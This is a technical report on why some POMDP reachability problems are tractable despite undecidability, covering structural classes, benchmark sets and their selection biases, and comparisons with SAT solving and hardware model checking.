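In the original Tiger problem, the agent cannot be certain where the tiger is until it opens a door, but the tiger doesn't move. Fijalkow and colleagues generalise this property to posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together leave only one possible next state. Transitions may still be random, as long as an agent that knew the previous state can work out the next one from its action and the observation. The earlier example of an intruder with a sensor qualifies because the intruder hears the alarm when it goes off. A robot that cannot tell whether its move succeeded does not qualify, because it loses track of its position even if it knew where it started.

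In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the number of states the agent considers possible never grows. Bordais and Raskin (2026) study the same condition under another name in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* and prove that it holds exactly when the agent's expected uncertainty, measured by entropy, never increases. In the Tiger problem, the first signal reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.61. A second signal that contradicts the first brings it back to 1 bit, but one that agrees is more likely and reduces it to 0.20, so the expected entropy after two signals is 0.40.

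Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any precision. The algorithm explores a tree of beliefs and uses three operations to handle branches that would otherwise never end.

The first operation, called a split, applies when the agent can keep collecting evidence without risk. In the Tiger problem, listening never ends the game, and the two positions produce different signal frequencies. The agent can therefore become as certain as it likes, and the algorithm treats the even belief as if the agent were about to learn the answer:

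V = ½ · V(tiger left) + ½ · V(tiger right) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

This one step finds the exact value even though there are infinitely many beliefs. An agent that waits for a lead of two signals wins with probability 0.970 and needs 2.7 signals on average, while waiting for a lead of three raises the probability to 0.9945 and the average to 4.2 signals.

Storm would also solve this problem easily, since full observation already gives the correct upper bound of 1. The problem becomes harder if the agent must also guess the result of a fair coin toss that took place before the game and that it never sees. The value is then 1/2. A checker that explores n signals and then uses the fully observed value still gets an upper bound of 1 for every n, because the agent could keep listening for all n signals, after which the estimate treats the coin as visible. The split gives the correct value because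 it separates left from right but keeps heads and tails together. Storm's grid also gives the exact value if it contains the two beliefs in which the tiger's position is certain and heads and tails are equally likely.

Once the agent has learned everything it can from safe actions, the algorithm uses an exit operation. At that point, safe actions can only rearrange the probabilities among the states, without changing their values. With N states, they can produce at most N! beliefs, and the algorithm compares all the ways of leaving them. In the Tiger problem with a coin, it compares the possible guesses once the tiger's position is certain.

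The third operation, a cut, removes states whose probability is below ε/(2N), where ε is the tolerance and N is the number of states. In the earlier trapdoor example, the probability of being in the dangerous room keeps shrinking but never reaches 0. With four states and a tolerance of 0.01, the threshold is 0.00125, and the cut happens after ten steps. The number of possible states never grows, so each branch has at most N cuts, and the total error from cutting is at most ε/2.

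If collecting evidence is risky, the tree may not need a split. When each use of the intruder's sensor has a 0.1 chance of setting off the alarm, the probability of surviving n uses is 0.9ⁿ, so exploring 44 uses leaves an error below 0.01. The general algorithm has a far worse guarantee, with a tree that can be doubly exponentially deep and a running time triply exponential in the size of the model. Fijalkow and colleagues know of no matching lower bound.

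### One of several known environments

A multi-environment MDP consists of several MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent sees the state but doesn't know which environment it is in. If each environment has a prior probability, the model is a posterior-deterministic POMDP in which only the environment is hidden, and the environment never changes.

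Bordais and Raskin use a deck with two kinds of card, one of which appears twice as often as the other. The player can draw cards, putting each one back, before guessing which kind is more common. Suppose the prior probability that kind 2 is more common is 3/4. This probability rises to 6/7 if the first card is of kind 2 and falls to 3/5 if it is of kind 1. The player would guess kind 2 in both cases, so a single draw does not improve the chance of success. If the first two cards are both of kind 1, the probability that kind 1 is more common is 4/7, and the best guess becomes kind 1.

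The algorithm works by eliminating environments. The agent's belief changes only when it takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ between environments. After enough of these informative actions, there is a high probability that at least one environment has become so unlikely that the algorithm can discard it with little error. When only one environment remains, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The number of informative actions needed is polynomial in the number of environments and digits of precision, but exponential in the binary length of the transition probabilities. The algorithm therefore needs exponential space in general, but only polynomial space if the probabilities are written in unary, where a denominator of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols.

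Bordais and Raskin show that any posterior-deterministic POMDP with a parity objective whose priorities the agent can observe can be translated into an exponentially larger multi-environment MDP. For reachability, this appears to improve on the triply exponential bound, because their algorithm needs only exponential space even on the larger model, and hence at most doubly exponential time.

A designer without a prior may want one policy that works in every environment. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy reaches the target almost surely in all of them. For general POMDPs, the corresponding problem is EXPTIME-complete. The policy can still need a lot of memory. One of their examples has 2n environments grouped in pairs. The agent first makes n observations, each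 of which rules out one environment from a different pair. It then has n guesses to identify the real one, so it must remember exactly which environments remain. With 20 environments and about 40 states, the policy needs at least 1,024 memory states.

Van der Vegt and colleagues also built a prototype on top of Storm that exploits the fact that an environment, once ruled out, stays ruled out. With limits of 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes, it was faster than Storm's general belief construction on almost all their benchmarks, so the structural condition gave a practical speedup as well as a better worst-case bound.

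### Measuring how far beliefs spread

The Tiger problem has infinitely many reachable beliefs, but most of them are nearly identical. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What makes some POMDP problems easy to approximate?*, measure this with a covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain all reachable beliefs. If the distance between two beliefs is the difference in their probabilities for "left", five balls of radius 0.05 are enough for the Tiger problem. Three are centred on 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, and the other two, centred on 0.030 and 0.970, contain all the more extreme beliefs. Reducing the radius to 0.01 raises the number only to seven.

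For discounted rewards, Hsu and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the covering number of the set of reachable beliefs. This number tends to be small when the agent observes much of the state directly or when only a few states are possible at a time. The problem is NP-hard if only the beliefs reached by an optimal policy have a small covering number, but it becomes easy again given a suitable set of beliefs that covers them. A planner that concentrates on beliefs near those an optimal policy reaches can therefore succeed even when the full set of reachable beliefs is large.

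In *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning*, Zhang, Littman and Chen (2012) compared the covering number with the performance of planning and learning programs. On several small benchmarks, it predicted difficulty much better than the number of states did. However, estimating the covering number requires exploring the reachable beliefs, which is a large part of the work a solver does anyway.

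The theorem cannot extend to undiscounted reachability. Every POMDP with N states has a finite covering number for every radius, with a bound that is simple to calculate. If the covering number limited the time needed to approximate the reachability value, an algorithm could approximate this value for every POMDP, which is impossible. Replacing a belief with a nearby one causes only a small error, but without discounting or a deadline, such errors can accumulate over an unlimited number of steps.

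*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) places a condition on the sensors instead. Under its definition, a POMDP is observable if, for some constant c > 0, any two beliefs that differ by d produce observation probabilities that differ by at least c · d. For listening in the Tiger problem, c is 0.7, because if the belief in "left" is p, the probability of hearing the tiger on the left is 0.15 + 0.7p.

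When observations are informative at every step, old information loses importance, and the agent can do nearly as well by remembering only its most recent actions and observations. For a fixed level of informativeness, the number of steps it needs to remember grows logarithmically with the number of states, the horizon and the required precision. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of SAT, no algorithm can do substantially better. Their results cover rewards over a finite horizon, so they apply to reachability only if there is a deadline.

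### Do these conditions explain the tools' success?

The table shows how hard it is to check whether a POMDP belongs to each class and what membership implies for reachability without a deadline.

| Class | Checking membership | Approximating the reachability value |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | Linear time | Exact answer, polynomial memory |
| Deterministic | Polynomial time | Exact answer, exponentially large MDP |
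| Weakly revealing | EXPTIME-complete | Impossible in general |
| Strongly revealing | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| Posterior-deterministic | Polynomial time | At most triply exponential time |
| Multi-environment with a prior | Immediate from the description | Exponential space, or polynomial space with unary probabilities |

Most of these checks only require a pass through the transitions. Weak revelation is the exception because it depends on everything the agent could do. A revelation can also take exponentially many steps to arrive. Belly and colleagues construct a weakly revealing POMDP with n + 2 states in which the first revelation takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a billion for 32 states.

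Whether a POMDP satisfies one of these conditions can depend on how the modeller writes it. If each state has a fixed observation, as in this report's definition, a strongly revealing POMDP is just an MDP, because every state that the system can enter must have its own observation. Golowich and colleagues' condition also fails in this format if two states share an observation, since an agent that is certain of one state sees the same thing as an agent that is certain of the other. A model with noisy sensors can therefore satisfy both conditions as written but violate both after the standard translation into this format. The translation does preserve posterior-determinism.

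Several models that Storm solved have a helpful structure. Crypt 4 and Crypt 6, for example, have finite belief MDPs. In the Orchard game with stolen fruit, each possible theft is one environment in a multi-environment MDP. Van der Vegt and colleagues say that the planning benchmarks RockSample and Hallway are also multi-environment MDPs. This is plausible for RockSample, in which a robot moves reliably among rocks of unknown quality. In the original Hallway problem, however, the robot's moves are noisy and it can lose track of its position, so the claim can hold only for a simplified version. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice, but leave the question to future work.

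Class membership does not fully explain which models the tools can solve. In the refuelling models, the robot moves unreliably and cannot see its position, so its state becomes uncertain again even after it is known. The tools still solved the versions with 208 and 470 states, and left a wide gap only on the version with 6,834. All three versions follow the same rules and differ mainly in size, so none of the classes above separates the two that were solved from the one that was not.

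Hsu and colleagues' distinction between all reachable beliefs and those that matter to an optimal policy fits this case better. On the 470-state model, Ho and colleagues' search succeeded with a tiny fraction of the beliefs that Storm explored. This suggests that a small set of beliefs was enough and that the difficulty lay in finding it. On the largest version, the relevant set may be much bigger, or the search may have explored the wrong beliefs.

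## What the benchmark collections can and cannot show

The search that solved the 470-state refuelling model left a wide gap on the 6,834-state version. Researchers have no representative sample of the POMDPs engineers write, so they can't tell which outcome is more typical. They do have several benchmark collections, but they built the best known of these for models without hidden state.

### A hundred problems without hidden state

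The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set is a shared collection for developers of probabilistic model checkers. Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues (2019), in *The quantitative verification benchmark set*, drew on verification and planning benchmarks, industrial case studies, biological models, fault trees (diagrams of how component failures cause a system to fail) and Petri nets (a notation for concurrent processes). By 2020 the set had 78 models, many adjustable in size. Each comes with properties to compute and a translation into a common file format.

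The set supplied the problems for QComp, a friendly competition among tools. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes the first edition, in which nine tools competed on 100 problems. Of these, 36 were Markov chains, 36 were MDPs and 28 combined choice and chance with continuous time, but none was a POMDP. Each tool had 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per problem, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value.

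The organisers picked the problems from wishlists submitted by the tools' developers, who knew the final selection in advance. Developers could also submit special settings for each problem. Of the 58 problems Storm shared with two other general-purpose checkers, it solved 45 with its default settings and 53 with special settings. Its developers had found those settings by trying every engine on every problem, which Hahn and colleagues say nobody can expect of a normal user.

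Because the correct values were known too, a developer could have tuned value iteration to stop as soon as its answer was just good enough to pass. The participants agreed not to do this and used a common stopping rule. But the rule did not guarantee that the error stayed within the allowed limit, and it put tools that did guarantee this at a disadvantage because their methods were slower. The 2020 edition therefore ran the same 100 problems in separate tracks for different strengths of guarantee. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that Storm solved 42 of 43 shared problems in the track that required a guaranteed relative error of at most one in a million. PRISM solved 36 and a third checker, mcsta, solved 33. None of the three gave a wrong answer there.

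In another track, the tools had ten minutes to get as close as they could to the correct value. The organisers had planned to compare the remaining errors, but the model checkers obtained exact results on almost all the problems, which left few errors to compare. So by 2020, much of the standard set was too easy to separate the leading tools by accuracy.

A POMDP competition could not score its entrants in the same way, because no general method supplies the reference values. The organisers could recompute the value of any finite-state controller that a tool returned. They could also detect an error if one tool's lower bound exceeded another's upper bound. But if the bounds were consistent and far apart, nobody would know which was closer to the true value.

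### Three POMDPs in 2023

The next edition covered problems for which tool support was "in its infancy", including POMDPs. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the POMDP category had three tools and three models, one for each tool. Each run had a limit of one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. The organisers decided against a direct comparison because they thought the differences between the tools would make it misleading. PAYNT, for example, searches for good controllers and cannot produce the upper bounds that PRISM and Storm compute.

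| Tool | Model | What the organisers varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Robot on a 4 × 4 grid, moves fail with probability 0.3 | Resolution of the belief grid | Bounds generally tightened, but no result above resolution 11 |
| Storm | Refuelling on a 10 × 10 grid | Resolution, and number of beliefs explored | Upper bound improved up to resolution 5, then memory ran out; lower bound improved, then levelled off |
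| PAYNT | Robot avoiding hazards on a 4 × 4 grid, moves fail with probability 0.1 | Size of the controller | Some memory helped greatly and more helped little; no result above size 5 |

The competition therefore produced no ranking of POMDP tools and no count of how often their bounds met. It does show how quickly extra effort stops improving the results. PRISM and PAYNT both reached their limits within the hour on the two 4 × 4 grid models, which have only 17 states each. The tools ran with default settings except for those being varied, and the organisers warn that tuning usually improves the results.

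Larger comparisons appear only in papers that introduce new methods. In one such paper, Ho and colleagues brought the bounds to within about 0.001 on eight of eleven models. Researchers choose the test models for their own methods, so this success rate depends on their choice.

### Where the POMDP test models come from

The three models of 2023 came from a public repository of the test models from three earlier papers. Each paper presented a method used in one of the three competing tools.

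The oldest of these test sets is the one Norman and colleagues used for PRISM in 2017. Bork and colleagues examined the cycles in its models and found that every POMDP in the set has a finite reachable belief MDP. PRISM's grid method did not rely on this finiteness, but an exact algorithm exists for every model in the set, so the method's successes there are no evidence about the models that make the general problem undecidable.

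Bork and colleagues changed some of the old models and added new ones to obtain infinite belief MDPs. One old model is a maze with 15 states and reliable moves. Its belief MDP is finite, and the lowest expected number of steps is 5.69. If each move fails with probability 0.1, the robot can no longer be sure where it is, and the belief MDP becomes infinite. Storm's lower and upper bounds on the lowest expected number of steps still met in the new version, at 6.32.

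The main results of 2020 cover nine models with finite belief MDPs and ten with infinite ones. Storm built the complete belief MDP for seven of the nine finite cases. Its lower and upper bounds met, to the precision reported, on three of the ten infinite cases. The results exclude small versions of the older models, and including them would probably have raised the number of belief MDPs that Storm built completely.

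The two groups also differ in subject matter. The finite group includes the cryptographers' protocol, a non-repudiation protocol and several network models. All ten models in the infinite group are mazes or grid worlds. Four are older puzzles with unreliable moves added, and six belong to three families based on standard planning problems. Protocols may rarely create unbounded uncertainty, in which case many engineers would never meet the undecidable case. Or people who wrote protocol models for a checker may have kept the uncertainty bounded so that the checker could handle them. The nineteen models are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

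### How selection changes a success rate

Most of these models come in families whose size the researcher can adjust. Suppose a tool closes the gap on the refuelling model for 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 grids but on nothing larger. It scores two out of two if the test set stops there, and two out of five if the set also includes grids of 10 × 10, 15 × 15 and 20 × 20. Researchers have a good reason to choose sizes near the limit of what their tools can solve in the allotted time, because models that every tool solves at once, or that no tool makes progress on, do little to show which method is better. But the resulting success rate mostly reflects the choice of sizes.

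Unsolved models are also less likely to reach a benchmark collection. If no tool can solve an engineer's model, the engineer has no result to publish and may simplify the model or give up on formal analysis. This effect is difficult to measure because abandoned models leave no record. Some unsolved models do reach the collections. The tables of Bork and colleagues include timeouts, memory failures and wide gaps, and later researchers made progress on some of those models.

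A third bias comes from the modelling itself. Modellers decide how finely to divide space, how many components to include and which events to treat as random, and those who know the tools will avoid choices that make the tools fail. This bias matters little to users who work in the same way, since the benchmarks resemble the models they will write. It matters more for models that a program generates from source code, sensor logs or another model, because nobody has adapted those to the checker.

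Competition rules can also exclude whole types of problem. Stamina, one of the tools in the 2020 competition, specialises in models with very many or infinitely many states. Only three of the 100 problems suited it, and none of them had infinitely many states. Budde and colleagues note that the competition therefore could not show Stamina's strengths.

Finally, developers can adapt their tools to a fixed set of problems. By 2020 Storm selected its engine automatically, using a decision tree based on features of the input. Without automatic selection, it solved 36 of the 43 shared problems mentioned above instead of 42. The developers restricted the choice to four options to avoid over-fitting, but the problems had been public since 2019, so a score on new problems would have been better evidence that the choice generalises.

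### When the benchmark set decides the winner

The best direct evidence of how much the selection of benchmarks matters again concerns fully observed models. In 2023 a group of tool developers compared the main algorithms for MDPs in *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. They then rewrote the study with new test sets and published it in a journal in March 2026 as *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. In the new version, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues write that some of the conclusions one might draw from the standard set are premature.

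Hartmanns and colleagues mainly criticize the standard set for lacking structural variety. None of its MDPs contains a non-trivial end component, which is a group of several states among which an agent can choose to keep moving forever. Such groups can stop upper bounds from improving, much like the waiting loop in the example from Ho and colleagues. Tests on the standard set would therefore miss software that handles end components badly. When Hartmanns and colleagues added models that contain them, they found signs that Storm handles them inefficiently. They also found wrong results from mcsta, which they attribute at least partly to bugs.

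They also assembled a new set of 80 problems. Starting from more than 400, they kept those on which at least one algorithm took over five seconds and at least one succeeded in under two minutes. This left 144, from which they chose the final set by hand. The rule removes problems too easy to be informative and keeps the total running time manageable, but it also removes every problem that none of the tested algorithms could solve in two minutes. The set is therefore good for comparing algorithms but cannot show how often they all fail.

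On these 80 problems, Storm's plain value iteration gave 74 correct answers, five wrong ones and one timeout or error. Linear programming takes polynomial time in theory, but with Gurobi, the most successful of the solvers tested, Storm gave only 47 correct answers and one wrong one. On this set, worst-case running time was a poor guide to performance in practice.

The ranking reversed on a different set of 200 MDPs, where value iteration was clearly worse than linear programming and gave many wrong answers. These MDPs come from a program that monitors a running system and estimates, from partial observations, how risky it is to let the system continue. The program generates each MDP by unrolling a model along a recorded sequence of observations. The resulting MDPs contain many transitions back to the start, as does the long chain in the first section.

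This matters for POMDPs because POMDP tools also generate MDPs when they explore beliefs. An algorithm that does well on hand-written MDPs may do badly on generated ones. Hartmanns and colleagues therefore advise great care when using a model checker as a subroutine. A new way of transforming a model may look better only because the checker's default algorithm happened to do badly on the MDPs that the old one produced.

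Small differences in speed are even less reliable. The same study ran six configurations on several machines. It was not uncommon for two algorithms to differ by 30% on more than ten problems on one machine but hardly at all on another. Reordering the states at random made value iteration two to eight times slower. A comparison on three or four POMDPs can therefore establish only very large differences.

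### Benchmarks on which one action is enough

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský et al., July 2026) suggests that many standard problems are easy in another sense. It presents a program that turns an MDP policy into a small decision tree so that people can understand it. The user specifies how much worse than optimal the tree may be. With a tolerance of 0.01, the tree shrank to a single node on nearly half of the benchmarks.

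A single node contains one action, which the agent takes wherever it is available. Elsewhere, the agent picks at random among the available actions. It needs to know only which actions are available. If one turned such a reachability problem into a POMDP by hiding everything else, the best success probability would fall by at most 0.01. A checker could use the fully observed value as its upper bound and the value of the one-action policy as its lower bound, and the two would be nearly equal without exploring any beliefs.

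A good policy can be simple and still be hard to find or slow to prove nearly optimal. But a POMDP benchmark made by hiding variables in a standard MDP could be nearly trivial. To guard against this, benchmark designers could report how much the best value falls when the state is hidden. The cryptographers' protocol would pass this test, since its value falls from 1 to 0.2.

### Four meanings of "solved"

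Researchers judge success on POMDPs by at least four standards. The strictest is an exact value, such as Storm's 0.2 for the protocol just mentioned. A weaker one is a small gap between proved upper and lower bounds. A third is an answer to a threshold question, which may need only one of the bounds. The weakest is a better policy than any found before, with no indication of how much better a policy could be.

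Whether bounds on a model settle a verification question depends on the probability threshold. The 2020 bounds on the 470-state refuelling model are 0.45 and 0.58. The lower bound proves that some policy reaches the target with probability above 0.4, and the upper bound proves that no policy does so with probability above 0.6. These bounds leave the question open for a threshold of 0.5, but the later bounds of 0.445 and 0.446 rule out that threshold too.

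A small gap between the bounds is not always useful. Suppose a verifier must show that an intruder gets in with probability at most one in a million, and a tool returns bounds of 0 and 0.001. The gap is closed by the standard of most POMDP comparisons, but the upper bound is a thousand times the permitted probability. QComp's rule for fully observed models was stricter in such cases because it limited the error relative to the true value. If the true probability was one in a million, the answer had to be correct to within one in a billion.

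Bounds of 0.1 and 0.4 are too loose to determine a value's first digit, but they are enough to show that a system respects a limit of 0.5. QComp's first edition did not reward such results, because nearly all its problems required a number. Hahn and colleagues point out that an algorithm can often stop early when the question is only whether the value lies above or below a limit. Success rates based on exact values or small gaps between bounds may therefore understate how often the tools could answer an engineer's actual question.

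Better policies are the hardest results to interpret. On the 20 × 20 refuelling grid, newer searches more than doubled the best known success probability, to 0.328, but the upper bound stayed close to 1. An optimal policy could therefore succeed anywhere from about a third of the time to nearly always. The 2026 comparison in which controllers extracted from neural networks beat SAYNT is hard to interpret for the same reason.

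### What a more telling benchmark would contain

A benchmark meant to show how often the tools work would have to take its models from applications. Its organisers could ask engineers in robotics, network security or medicine for models they had written for their own purposes, and accept these before anyone ran a checker on them. Each model would come with the threshold its owner cares about, so that the organisers could count how often a tool settles the threshold question as well as how often it closes the gap between its lower and upper bounds. Some of the models should stay secret until the tools are submitted. Hahn and colleagues suggested in 2019 that later competitions might need problems unknown to the participants.

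The collection would also keep its unsolved instances. For each family, the organisers could increase the size until every tool failed and publish the best lower and upper bounds at each step. The size at which these bounds diverge is more informative than a percentage, and later tools could start from the published bounds. The refuelling family, for instance, jumps from 8 × 8 to 20 × 20, which hides where the difficulty begins.

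Some artificial instances would be useful as controls. Benchmark organisers could take a two-counter machine known to halt after ten steps and translate it into a POMDP, as in Condon and Lipton's proof. The model would test whether a tool can find a long, precise plan that the organisers know exists, but it would not show how often engineers need such plans.

Measures of structure would be the most difficult addition. Hartmanns and colleagues write that the field still has to identify and quantify the properties that make an MDP hard for a given algorithm, and offer their 80 problems as a first step. For POMDPs, a benchmark could record whether the belief MDP is finite, which of the decidable classes the model belongs to, how many distinct beliefs appear within a fixed number of steps, and how much memory the best known controller uses. If one of these measures predicted where the gap stays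 open on models from several fields, an engineer could estimate the chances of closing it before starting the analysis, which is not possible from the number of states that every published table includes.

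## How far the comparison with SAT solving and hardware verification holds

SAT researchers have spent decades looking for structural measures that predict which problems are easy, and they have far more test problems than POMDP researchers have. The best-known argument for ignoring worst-case results also comes from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. Yet *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes SAT solvers as primary tools for solving hard computational problems. Moshe Vardi wrote in *Communications of the ACM* (2014) that solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and that worst-case analysis reveals very little about how algorithms behave on such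 formulas.

By analogy, undecidability may matter as little to users of POMDP tools as NP-completeness does to users of SAT solvers. *SAT Solvers* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, reports that at a workshop that year, Ed Clarke, who won a Turing Award for his work on model checking, and others said their solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally.

### How clause learning works

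A solver receives the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of variables and negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Here is a small example, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

(p ∨ q), (¬p ∨ ¬q), (r ∨ s), (r ∨ ¬s), (¬r ∨ s), (¬r ∨ ¬s).

Suppose the solver guesses that p is true. The clause (¬p ∨ ¬q) then forces q to be false. Next, the solver guesses that r is true. The clause (¬r ∨ s) forces s to be true, which violates (¬r ∨ ¬s).

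A solver that only backtracks would try r false, fail again, return to p, and repeat both failures with p false. If the formula had twenty independent pairs like p and q and the solver guessed them first, it would repeat the two failures about a million times.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this by tracing each failure to the clauses that caused it. In this example, those clauses are (¬r ∨ s) and (¬r ∨ ¬s), which together imply ¬r because s and ¬s cannot both be true. The solver adds ¬r to the formula and undoes its guesses. With r false, (r ∨ s) requires s to be true and (r ∨ ¬s) requires s to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula has no solution, and the solver doesn't need to try p false.

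Fichte and colleagues trace the breakthrough in SAT solving to two solvers, GRASP and Chaff, and to formulas from bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can fail within a fixed number of steps. On these formulas, clause learning was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Progress since then has come more from better algorithms than from faster computers, as shown by an experiment that ran 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware.

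### Explanations that did not hold up

Combining two clauses into a new one is called resolution, and the clauses a solver learns form a resolution proof. A formula whose shortest resolution proof is exponentially long therefore takes a CDCL solver exponential time, however well it guesses. One example is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that proof size explains such failures but gives little insight into why solvers succeed on other formulas. Even when a short proof exists, finding one is NP-hard in general.

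Treewidth looked more promising. It measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and here the graph has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n points are connected to each other has treewidth n − 1. Some algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the length of the formula, so low treewidth would explain why long formulas can be easy to solve.

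In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) compared treewidth with solver performance on 287 of the 292 industrial instances from the 2009 SAT competition. Computing the exact treewidth was infeasible, so he computed lower and upper bounds. Some instances that the winning solver failed to solve in 10,000 seconds had lower treewidth than some it solved, since their upper bounds were below the solved instances' lower bounds. Among the solved instances, the bounds hardly changed with solving time.

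Industrial formulas also tend to have strong community structure: their variables form groups with many connections within each group and few between them. The usual measure of this, modularity, ranges from −0.5 to 1, and high values correlate with short solving times. But formulas with high modularity can still be hard. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work by Mull and others found some that require exponentially long proofs.

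A formula made of 100 copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, shows why this is possible. Treating each copy as a community gives a modularity of 0.99. Resolution can combine only clauses that share a variable, so a proof must refute one of the copies on its own, which takes as long as refuting the original formula.

Li and colleagues therefore divided communities repeatedly into smaller ones. A model based on this hierarchy explained 83% of the variation in solving time. However, their 10,869 formulas included cryptographic, random and hand-crafted formulas as well as industrial ones, and the model may fit well partly because it distinguishes these types.

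A third idea is that a few variables control the whole formula. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if, whatever values they take, simple forced steps settle the rest. In the example above, r alone is a strong backdoor. A formula with a known strong backdoor of 20 variables needs at most about a million checks, however long it is.

In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017), the smallest backdoors found in application formulas contained 35% of the variables on average, even under a definition that allows for clause learning. In a formula with a million variables, that would leave 350,000 to guess. Together with the numbers of variables and clauses, treewidth explained 5% of the variation in solving time on these formulas, community structure 6% and backdoors 14%. The best combination of measures explained 29%.

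### A more promising explanation from 2026

Singh and colleagues start from how a SAT solver appears to work through formulas from circuit verification. Checking a circuit for K steps gives a formula with one chunk of clauses per step. The solver can process the chunks in order if a short summary captures everything in the finished chunks that matters for the rest. Such a summary, called an interpolant, follows from the finished chunks, contradicts the remaining ones, and uses only variables that both sides share. A chain of interpolants through the whole formula is called a proofdoor.

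They prove that a formula with n variables has a resolution proof whose size is at most proportional to

n · 3^(w+s) · k · c,

where k is the number of chunks and c is the largest number of clauses in an interpolant. The number w measures how entangled each chunk is, in a way similar to treewidth, and each clause of an interpolant depends on at most s clauses of the previous one. If w and s grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and k and c no faster than n, the proof has polynomial size.

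Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on 766 circuits from the Hardware Model Checking Competition, which they unrolled for up to 100 steps. They ran a CDCL solver without its usual simplification steps and fitted curves to its running times. The running time grew linearly with the size of the formula for 333 circuits, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, and 17 were unclassified. Without clause learning, it grew linearly for only 169 circuits and exponentially for 236.

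These results contradict the claim that natural instances are all easy, since about a fifth of the circuits showed exponential growth. They also count against treewidth and modularity as explanations for why some instances are easy. Unrolling a circuit adds similar chunks in a row, so an algorithm based on treewidth would take linear time on every family. Modularity was high both in families with linear growth and in those with exponential growth.

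Proofdoors separated the two groups better. Interpolants usually stayed bounded in size on the linear families and grew exponentially on most of the exponential ones. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the solver's learned clauses had the same effect as the interpolants, in the same order. Where the check finished for one type of interpolant, the clauses did so on 102 of 133 linear families and 7 of 18 exponential ones. The evidence for the exponential families is thin, because another 53 checks timed out and a formula may have small interpolants that nobody has computed.

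A further experiment shuffled the clauses and literals of formulas from linear families. Shuffling barely changes the problem and leaves the graph of variables the same, but solving took more than eight times as long on average. The order in which a program writes out a formula can therefore greatly affect solving time, and no measure based on the graph can detect this effect.

Vardi wrote in 2014 that nobody understood why the solvers' heuristics were so effective. In March 2026, Vijay Ganesh and his co-authors on the proofdoor theorem still saw no rigorous account of which real-world formulas are tractable for CDCL and why. Two months later, Ganesh and Vardi both worked on the 766-circuit study. It reports that proofdoors are the only measure it examined that distinguishes linear from exponential families. Computing a proofdoor is often harder than solving the formula, so engineers can't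 use proofdoors to predict running times. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether it has proofs of polynomial size.

SAT users rely on long experience with similar formulas because no theory predicts which ones will be easy. POMDP users have much less experience to draw on. However, the proofdoor idea has a parallel in POMDPs, where tools do well if a small set of beliefs summarises all the history relevant to a good policy.

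### Hardware verification

Deciding whether a circuit with a given number of memory bits can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Property-directed reachability, which Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011 under the name IC3, looks for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, excludes every bad state and stays true after every step. For each i, the method keeps a list of clauses that hold in all states reachable within i steps. If a state allowed by the latest list can lead to a bad state, a SAT solver checks whether any state allowed one step earlier leads to that state. If one does, the method repeats the check for the earlier state, and a chain of these states back to the start shows that the circuit can really fail. If none does, the method adds a clause that excludes the state. It first deletes as many literals from the clause as it safely can, so that the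 clause also excludes many similar states. When two successive lists contain the same clauses, those clauses form an inductive invariant.

Suppose a 64-bit counter starts at 0, increases by 2 at each step, and must never reach 7. The condition "the counter is not 7" is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and leads to 7. A clause that excludes only the number 7 has 64 literals, one per bit. Deleting all but the last literal leaves "the last bit is 0", which is true at the start and stays true whenever the counter increases by 2. This proves that the counter never reaches 7, without enumerating the 2⁶³ states it can reach.

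*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results on benchmarks drawn from a pool of 20,532. The organisers removed 5,412 that every participant solved within ten seconds and sampled from the rest, limiting the number from any one family. Each run had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory.

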